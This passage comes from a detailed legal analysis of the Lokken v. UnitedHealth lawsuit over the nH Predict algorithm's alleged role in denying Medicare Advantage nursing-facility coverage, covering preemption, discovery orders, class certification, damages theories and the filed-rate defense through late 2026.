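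Judge Tunheim accepted that this reasoning also fits the Medicare clause, but he thought other differences outweighed it. The Medicare clause has "any" where the boating statute has "a", which suggests a wider reach. The boating statute also expressly preserves common-law claims, unlike the Medicare Act. CMS had stated that the clause displaces at least some common law. The contract claims were therefore not automatically exempt, and the judge had to examine each claim separately.

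The judge took his test from *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Wehbi* (2021), in which the Eighth Circuit reviewed North Dakota's rules for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers. Under *Wehbi*, federal law displaces a state law that regulates the same subject matter as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose. A "standard" has to be a statute or a published regulation, so CMS's 2024 guidance on algorithms cannot displace state law by itself, as Asp had argued at the hearing.

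Much depends on how broadly a court reads "subject matter." The plaintiffs stressed that the Eighth Circuit had let North Dakota keep a conflict-of-interest rule even though a federal regulation also addressed conflicts, because the two covered different kinds. Pappas answered that pharmacy benefit managers are a step removed from patients, whereas Medicare's rules directly govern a patient's nursing stay. Judge Tunheim was not sure that the Eighth and Ninth Circuit tests differ much in practice, but he applied *Wehbi*.

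| Claim | Result | Judge Tunheim's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | The court only has to check whether UnitedHealth did what its plan documents said |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Proceeds | Same as for breach of contract |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide what UnitedHealth owed for care, and Medicare rules determine what a plan covers |
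| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable |
| Negligence per se (Oregon) | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how and when insurers decide claims and notify patients |
| Unfair insurance practices (Minnesota) | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how and when insurers decide claims |
| Unfair competition (California) | Dismissed | Same as for the Minnesota claim |

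The plaintiffs had one other argument for saving the last three claims. Under *Wehbi*, states can fill in the details where a federal standard is very general, and the plaintiffs said their state laws did this by requiring insurers to investigate claims reasonably. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs had not shown that states traditionally control Medicare coverage decisions, and because the federal rule on medical necessity already lists what insurers must consider, so a state requirement to be "reasonable" would add little. He dismissed all five claims with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs can't refile them.

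### Can both halves of the ruling be right?

The judge applied the exhaustion rule to every claim because he held that each was inseparable from a denial of benefits. He also held that the contract claims were not preempted, because he could decide them without applying Medicare's coverage rules. The two holdings are in some tension, but exhaustion depends on what the dispute is about, while preemption depends on what the court would have to decide to resolve it.

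Suppose a plan promised that a physician in the member's own state would make every coverage decision, and a physician in another state then ended a member's coverage for nursing care. The member's lawsuit would arise from a benefits decision, but a court could determine whether the insurer had broken its promise by checking where the physician worked, without deciding whether the member still needed the care.

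UnitedHealth's plans promise that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, which is close to the federal rule on who must review denials. Pappas (2025) made this similarity his first objection in a letter of March 7, 2025, asking for permission to seek reconsideration. He wrote that the promise tracks the federal rule, which the judge had cited when he dismissed other claims. If a state-law duty about who reviews a denial covers the same subject as the federal rule, it is hard to see why that would change when the duty comes from a contract, and the ruling doesn't really explain it.

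The plaintiffs' answer of March 13, written by their lawyer Glenn Danas, offers a better explanation (Danas, 2025). It cites *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), a dispute over changes to a frequent-flyer program. Federal law bars states from regulating airline prices and services, but the Supreme Court let customers sue an airline for breaking its own promises. A court that enforces such a promise holds the company to terms it accepted, without imposing state policy. The same reasoning would explain why UnitedHealth's contract can create a duty that Minnesota's insurance statute cannot.

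The comparison with airlines is limited because *Wolens* concerned a different statute and airlines have more freedom to write their own terms. Pappas pointed out that CMS regulates the form, content and accuracy of the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's plan. A sentence that a regulator requires looks less like a voluntary promise. Neither lawyer showed whether CMS had required the sentence at issue. UnitedHealth may have had some choice, since the regulation is worded differently. It covers the review of denials and doesn't mention "Clinical Services Staff".

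Pappas also argued that the court could not award damages without deciding how much more care each patient was entitled to under Medicare rules. Danas replied that members could instead recover the difference in value between a plan in which doctors decide and one in which AI does. Pappas further argued that Medicare has its own remedies for a breach of the plan. Danas answered that Medicare appeals deal only with benefits and offer nothing for other broken promises. That answer supports the judge's view that the appeals would be futile, but it is harder to reconcile with his finding that the contract claims are fundamentally about benefits.

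Pappas also acknowledged in a footnote that UnitedHealth uses nH Predict, not to decide coverage but "for other purposes as permitted by CMS."

### What the remaining claims can cover

The complaint's contract claims rely on more than the sentence about physicians. They also accuse UnitedHealth of unfair investigations, inaccurate explanations and unreasonable denials. In case the claims continued, Pappas asked the judge to limit them to breaches of the Evidence of Coverage and to rule out damages based on how much care UnitedHealth should have covered.

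In a later order, Judge Tunheim let his decision stand but confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

The limit means the plaintiffs have to prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides coverage, rather than that a denial was medically wrong. If a physician read a patient's whole file, misjudged her progress and ended coverage while she still needed daily therapy, UnitedHealth would have kept that promise, and the patient would have to rely on a Medicare appeal. If the program alone ended coverage for a patient who had recovered, UnitedHealth would have broken its promise even though the denial was medically correct. That patient would not have lost any care that Medicare covers, but might still have received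 a less valuable plan than the one UnitedHealth sold.

The plaintiffs allege something between these two cases, in which a medical director signs the denial but feels unable to depart from the predicted date. The February ruling doesn't say how much independent judgment a physician must use to "make" the decision, as the plan promises. The rest of the plan sentence may help the plaintiffs, because it says staff and physicians decide based on whether care is appropriate and covered. A physician who approved a date to avoid punishment would arguably be deciding on some other basis. But if the plaintiffs tried to prove this by showing that the care was appropriate, they would be asking the court to apply the Medicare criteria that the judge said it would not need.

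The good-faith claim faces a similar difficulty. The plaintiffs partly base it on the accusation that UnitedHealth handed claim review to nH Predict, and that accusation fits the promise about physicians. They also accuse UnitedHealth of failing to investigate claims thoroughly and objectively. Unless they can tie this second accusation to a term in the plan, it closely resembles the bad-faith claim the judge dismissed.

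The alleged 90% reversal rate also matters less to the remaining claims, because physicians can make wrong decisions without using software. Records of how often reviewers departed from the predicted date would be much better evidence of a breach.

Other courts don't have to follow Judge Tunheim. Georgetown Law tracks a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in the federal court for western Kentucky. Kentucky is in the Sixth Circuit, so *Wehbi* doesn't bind that court, and a judge there could adopt the Ninth Circuit's view of preemption. The two courts may agree more on exhaustion, since Judge Tunheim cited a Sixth Circuit decision to support his definition of irreparable harm.

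## Documents, damages and the path to class certification, 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence about who really ended the patients' coverage is in UnitedHealth's files. The plaintiffs must get it through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side has to hand over relevant documents and information. Since the February 2025 ruling, the parties have fought mainly over how much UnitedHealth must produce and whether that material must cover only the eight patients or everyone the plaintiffs hope to represent.

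On September 4, 2025, the plaintiffs named a former naviHealth medical director and two former care coordinators as sources for the complaint, in answers they later attached to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Their lawyers had also consulted more than 150 people who believe that naviHealth used nH Predict to deny their claims. The medical director could be the most important of these witnesses because only physicians may deny care, but the answers don't include what she told the lawyers.

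### The request to start with eight patients

On August 21, 2025, UnitedHealth asked Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing facility care to the eight named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the facts are not in real dispute. Expert work and discovery about other members would begin only if the plaintiffs survived summary judgment.

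According to the *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth's first stage of discovery would have covered the patients' records, training materials and policies on nH Predict, but not staff discipline or the program's design history. There was a reasonable case for starting this way, because if the eight files showed physicians making independent decisions, the plaintiffs' own claims would probably fail and UnitedHealth would avoid a search covering thousands of employees. But a file can show that a physician signed a denial without showing why. Evidence about staff discipline and the program's design could show whether reviewers felt free to depart from the predicted date.

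Elkins refused the request at a hearing on September 4 and explained why four days later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). She wrote that the plan would save time only if UnitedHealth won summary judgment, and that otherwise the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. She also noted that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery from the start and first proposed two stages only after losing part of its motion to dismiss.

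Her other main reason was that the two stages would need much of the same evidence. Before the case can become a class action, the court must certify a class, which allows the named plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone similarly affected. The Supreme Court observed in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that this decision often overlaps with the facts of the underlying claims. For example, an instruction to reviewers to follow the predicted date would help prove both that UnitedHealth broke its promise to Gene Lokken and that it treated other members the same way. Elkins expected the parties to argue over which stage each document belonged to. She also rejected UnitedHealth's view that Judge Tunheim had limited discovery to the named plaintiffs by limiting the claims to the Evidence of Coverage.

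At the same hearing, she denied the plaintiffs' first motion to compel documents as premature and told the parties to negotiate. They made some progress, but in January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a second motion, saying UnitedHealth still refused to search for records on several subjects, including the program's development and the discipline of employees who didn't follow it.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

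Elkins granted much of that motion on March 9, 2026. The table uses the seven categories in the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

| What the plaintiffs sought | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, training and analysis of nH Predict | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017, and documents discussing the program | Records on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
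| Development and use of nH Predict | Documents on its goals, design, approval and use, and the names of those who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| The purchase of naviHealth and company finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
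| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
| UnitedHealth's AI Review Board | Documents on its oversight of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff behind the Notices of Medicare Non-Coverage | Names and contact details of those involved in notices to 300 members, and names of those who train reviewers to use nH Predict | Names of the staff involved in every member's notice |

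UnitedHealth had wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it says naviHealth began using nH Predict for its members. Elkins wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare the company's practices before and after that date. The earlier documents could also help explain the rise in denials that the Senate subcommittee reported. A change in reviewers' instructions in 2019 would suggest that nH Predict contributed to the rise, while a change only in 2021 would make naviHealth's takeover of post-acute care management the likelier cause.

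The incentive records are probably the most useful for the contract claims. The known 1% target applied to case managers, who could not deny care. A similar target for medical directors, or a warning to one who had approved too many extra days, would be much stronger evidence that physicians weren't really deciding. If the records showed no such pressure, they would support UnitedHealth's account.

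Design documents could show whether the developers meant the program to replace a physician's judgment or to help plan discharges, but not how reviewers used it years later. The savings projections would help the plaintiffs if UnitedHealth expected to save money because reviewers would end coverage on the predicted dates, but savings from better discharge planning would be consistent with the company's defense. UnitedHealth argued that trying to increase profits is not evidence of bad faith.

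Records from the AI Review Board might show what UnitedHealth knew about the program's use and whether anyone raised concerns. The names connected with the 300 notices would let the plaintiffs question people who handled ordinary cases, not just those their lawyers selected. If the 300 were a random sample and the lawyers also obtained the case files, they could estimate how often coverage ended on the predicted date to within about six percentage points. But the order doesn't specify how to choose the 300, and this part of it requires only names and contact details.

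Without the code and data, outside experts can't rerun nH Predict or check how it chooses similar patients. They also can't test whether its estimates are too short because some patients left nursing homes when they ran out of money. Elkins found that this material was not relevant to the contract claims. Her finding fits the February ruling, under which those claims depend on who made the coverage decisions, not on whether the decisions were medically right. Experts could still compare the predicted dates with the dates coverage ended, which would require the program's predictions but not its code. That comparison would bear directly on the contract claims but would not measure the program's error rate.

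Elkins excluded rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals because a UnitedHealth declaration stated that naviHealth doesn't use the program there, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. The declaration is hard for them to rebut because UnitedHealth holds most of the records that could contradict it. They may still find such evidence in the general documents about nH Predict that UnitedHealth has to produce.

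The original deadline was March 30. UnitedHealth asked for 30 more days, citing the volume and complexity of records covering almost a decade, and the court extended the deadline to April 29, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. Elkins then extended some deadlines again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). UnitedHealth had until May 6 to provide the government investigation records and the names connected with the 300 notices, and until May 20 to provide the disciplinary records.

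### Who would belong to the class

The plaintiffs plead the two surviving claims on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of members whom UnitedHealth denied benefits "due to" nH Predict. Because of that wording, a court can't tell who belongs to the class without first deciding whether the program or a physician caused each denial, which is the main dispute in the lawsuit.

If UnitedHealth proved at trial that physicians had made every decision, nobody would have lost benefits "due to" nH Predict. The class would then have no members, and other patients could argue that the verdict didn't bind them. Lawyers call a class defined this way a fail-safe class, and courts often refuse to certify one because its members can't lose.

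The plaintiffs could instead propose a definition based on records, such as every member who received an nH Predict estimate and then a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage for a nursing facility stay. UnitedHealth could identify those people without admitting anything about the cause of the denials. But the class would include patients whose physicians had read the whole file and reached their own conclusions.

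A court can generally certify a class that seeks money only if the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. The plaintiffs would therefore need evidence of a general practice, such as a company-wide rule that punished reviewers for departing from the predicted discharge date. If the pressure to follow that date depended on the supervisor, UnitedHealth could argue that the court would have to examine each denial separately. A nationwide class also raises the question of which state's contract law applies to each member.

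### Two ways to measure the loss

In their September 2025 answers, the plaintiffs primarily sought price-premium damages, the amount members allegedly overpaid for a plan that did not review claims as promised. "Premium" here means the overpayment, not the monthly insurance payment. As an alternative, they sought compensation for the harm the breach caused.

The two can be far apart. In an invented example, a plan costs $40 a month, and an expert calculates that it would be worth only $34 if members knew that software might decide their claims. Each member who pays the full price loses $6 a month, or $72 a year. A day in a nursing facility costs $400.

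| Invented member | Price-premium damages for one year | Compensation for the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $40 a month; an independent physician would have approved 20 more days, which she paid for herself | $72 | $8,000 |
| Pays $40 a month; an independent physician would have ended coverage on the same date | $72 | $0 |
| Pays no monthly premium; an independent physician would have approved 10 more days, which he paid for himself | $0 | $4,000 |

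The price-premium theory suits a class better because a single calculation can cover everyone who paid the same price for the same promise. The court wouldn't need to read medical records or decide how much longer a patient needed care. To calculate compensation for denied care, the court would have to determine what an independent physician would have decided for each patient. That would involve thousands of individual inquiries and applying the Medicare coverage rules that Judge Tunheim said the contract claims could avoid.

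The theory has its own weaknesses. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) points out that many members pay no monthly premium. The plaintiffs could argue that these members still received a less valuable plan, but it is harder to say what they overpaid. The theory also applies equally to healthy members, who bought the same promise and never needed a nursing home, but the class as pleaded leaves them out. The plaintiffs' expert will also have to show that physician review affects a plan's value, and by how much.

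Price-premium damages may be easier to pursue as a class, but they may be a worse option for the patients who lost the most. Lokken's family paid about $150,000, and a refund of part of his premiums would cover only a tiny share of that.

### The filed-rate defense

The dispute over damages led to a second dispute, over UnitedHealth's dealings with CMS. Each year a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid estimating the monthly cost of covering a member, and CMS compares it with a local benchmark. If the approved bid is above the benchmark, members or other payers cover the difference. If it is below, the insurer returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits.

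In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for all of UnitedHealth's bids since the 2017 plan year, which UnitedHealth said numbered more than 6,000. They wanted to compare the amount of post-acute care priced into the bids with the amount available to members after naviHealth and nH Predict came into use. According to UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs' lawyers said on an April 30 call that they suspected the company of overstating how much care members would use so that CMS would approve higher rates.

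UnitedHealth called this a new theory. On August 10 it asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that in effect revise a price filed with or approved by a regulator. It relied on *Crumley v. Time Warner Cable* (2009), in which the Eighth Circuit said customers can't recover the difference between the approved rate and the rate a regulator might have approved without the alleged misconduct. According to UnitedHealth, this rule applies even when customers allege fraud.

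The plaintiffs replied on August 17 that the defense came too late. The deadline for changing the answer had passed more than a year earlier, and they had told UnitedHealth about price-premium damages in July 2024. UnitedHealth had announced the defense in a letter on May 14, 2026, then waited almost three months to file its motion. The plaintiffs say that during that time it tried to make their consent a condition of producing the bid documents. UnitedHealth says it was trying to settle both disputes together.

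The plaintiffs had a helpful precedent from Judge Tunheim, the judge in their case. In 2022, in *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, he refused to let an insurer add the same defense late. UnitedHealth answered that discovery had closed in that case, while in this one nobody had yet taken a deposition (sworn questioning of a witness before trial).

Elkins granted UnitedHealth's motion on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave no reasons in its entry and said that no written order would follow. The ruling allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defense but did not decide whether the defense was valid. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on September 4.

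Whether it works will depend largely on how the plaintiffs calculate their damages. If their expert argues that CMS would have approved a lower rate had UnitedHealth submitted different figures, the expert will be making almost exactly the comparison that *Crumley* forbids. The expert could instead accept $40 as a fair price for the promised plan and calculate how much less the actual plan was worth. The plaintiffs cite *Harvey v. Centene* (2018), in which a federal court in Washington State allowed claims that accepted the approved premiums and sought damages for coverage the insurer allegedly hadn't provided.

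UnitedHealth also disputes this version, arguing that a filed rate includes the service as well as the price, so a court that reduced the value of the service would still be changing what CMS approved. That argument is weaker if CMS never knew about the practice. In a 2023 decision in *Taqueria*, Judge Tunheim declined to apply the filed-rate doctrine to insurance practices that the company in that case had not disclosed to its regulator. UnitedHealth's disclosures to CMS about nH Predict may therefore matter a good deal, and it has agreed to produce those it made outside government investigations.

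The defense is much weaker against a claim for the cost of denied care, because that claim doesn't depend on whether the premium was too high. But the plaintiffs would probably find it much harder to get a class certified on that claim alone.

### The plaintiffs who have died and the dates ahead

Lokken, Jackie Martin and Carolyn Williams died before the amended complaint. Frank Perry and Carol Clemens have died since, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs. William Hull died in February 2026. In July the *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace him with the executors of his estate, his wife Barbara Hull and daughter Lora Powell.

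That left Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner as the only surviving patients among the eight when UnitedHealth filed its August motion. Of the two, only Kell had a nursing facility stay that UnitedHealth cut short, so she is the only living plaintiff whose denials clearly fall within the area where it acknowledges using nH Predict. The estates can continue the contract claims, and much of the evidence is in company records. But the six patients who died can no longer testify about their condition when coverage ended, and an order changing how UnitedHealth reviews claims would come too late for them.

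The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 21, 2026) is the latest full timetable found. It set deadlines of December 31, 2026, for the class certification motion and March 4, 2027, for UnitedHealth's opposition. Fact discovery was to end a week after the opposition deadline, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

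Some of those dates have probably moved. When Elkins allowed the filed-rate defense, she gave the plaintiffs an extra month, until October 14, to disclose their experts on class certification. Under the May timetable, this would have cut UnitedHealth's time to respond with its own experts from twelve weeks to eight. She gave the parties until September 14 to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

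In late September, social media posts presented the lawsuit and its 90% figure as breaking news. Potter (2026) responded in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case was nearly three years old. As of early December 2026, the latest court filing found was the amended answer of September 4. Searches found no revised timetable, class certification motion, settlement or later ruling, so it is unclear whether the December 31 deadline still applies.
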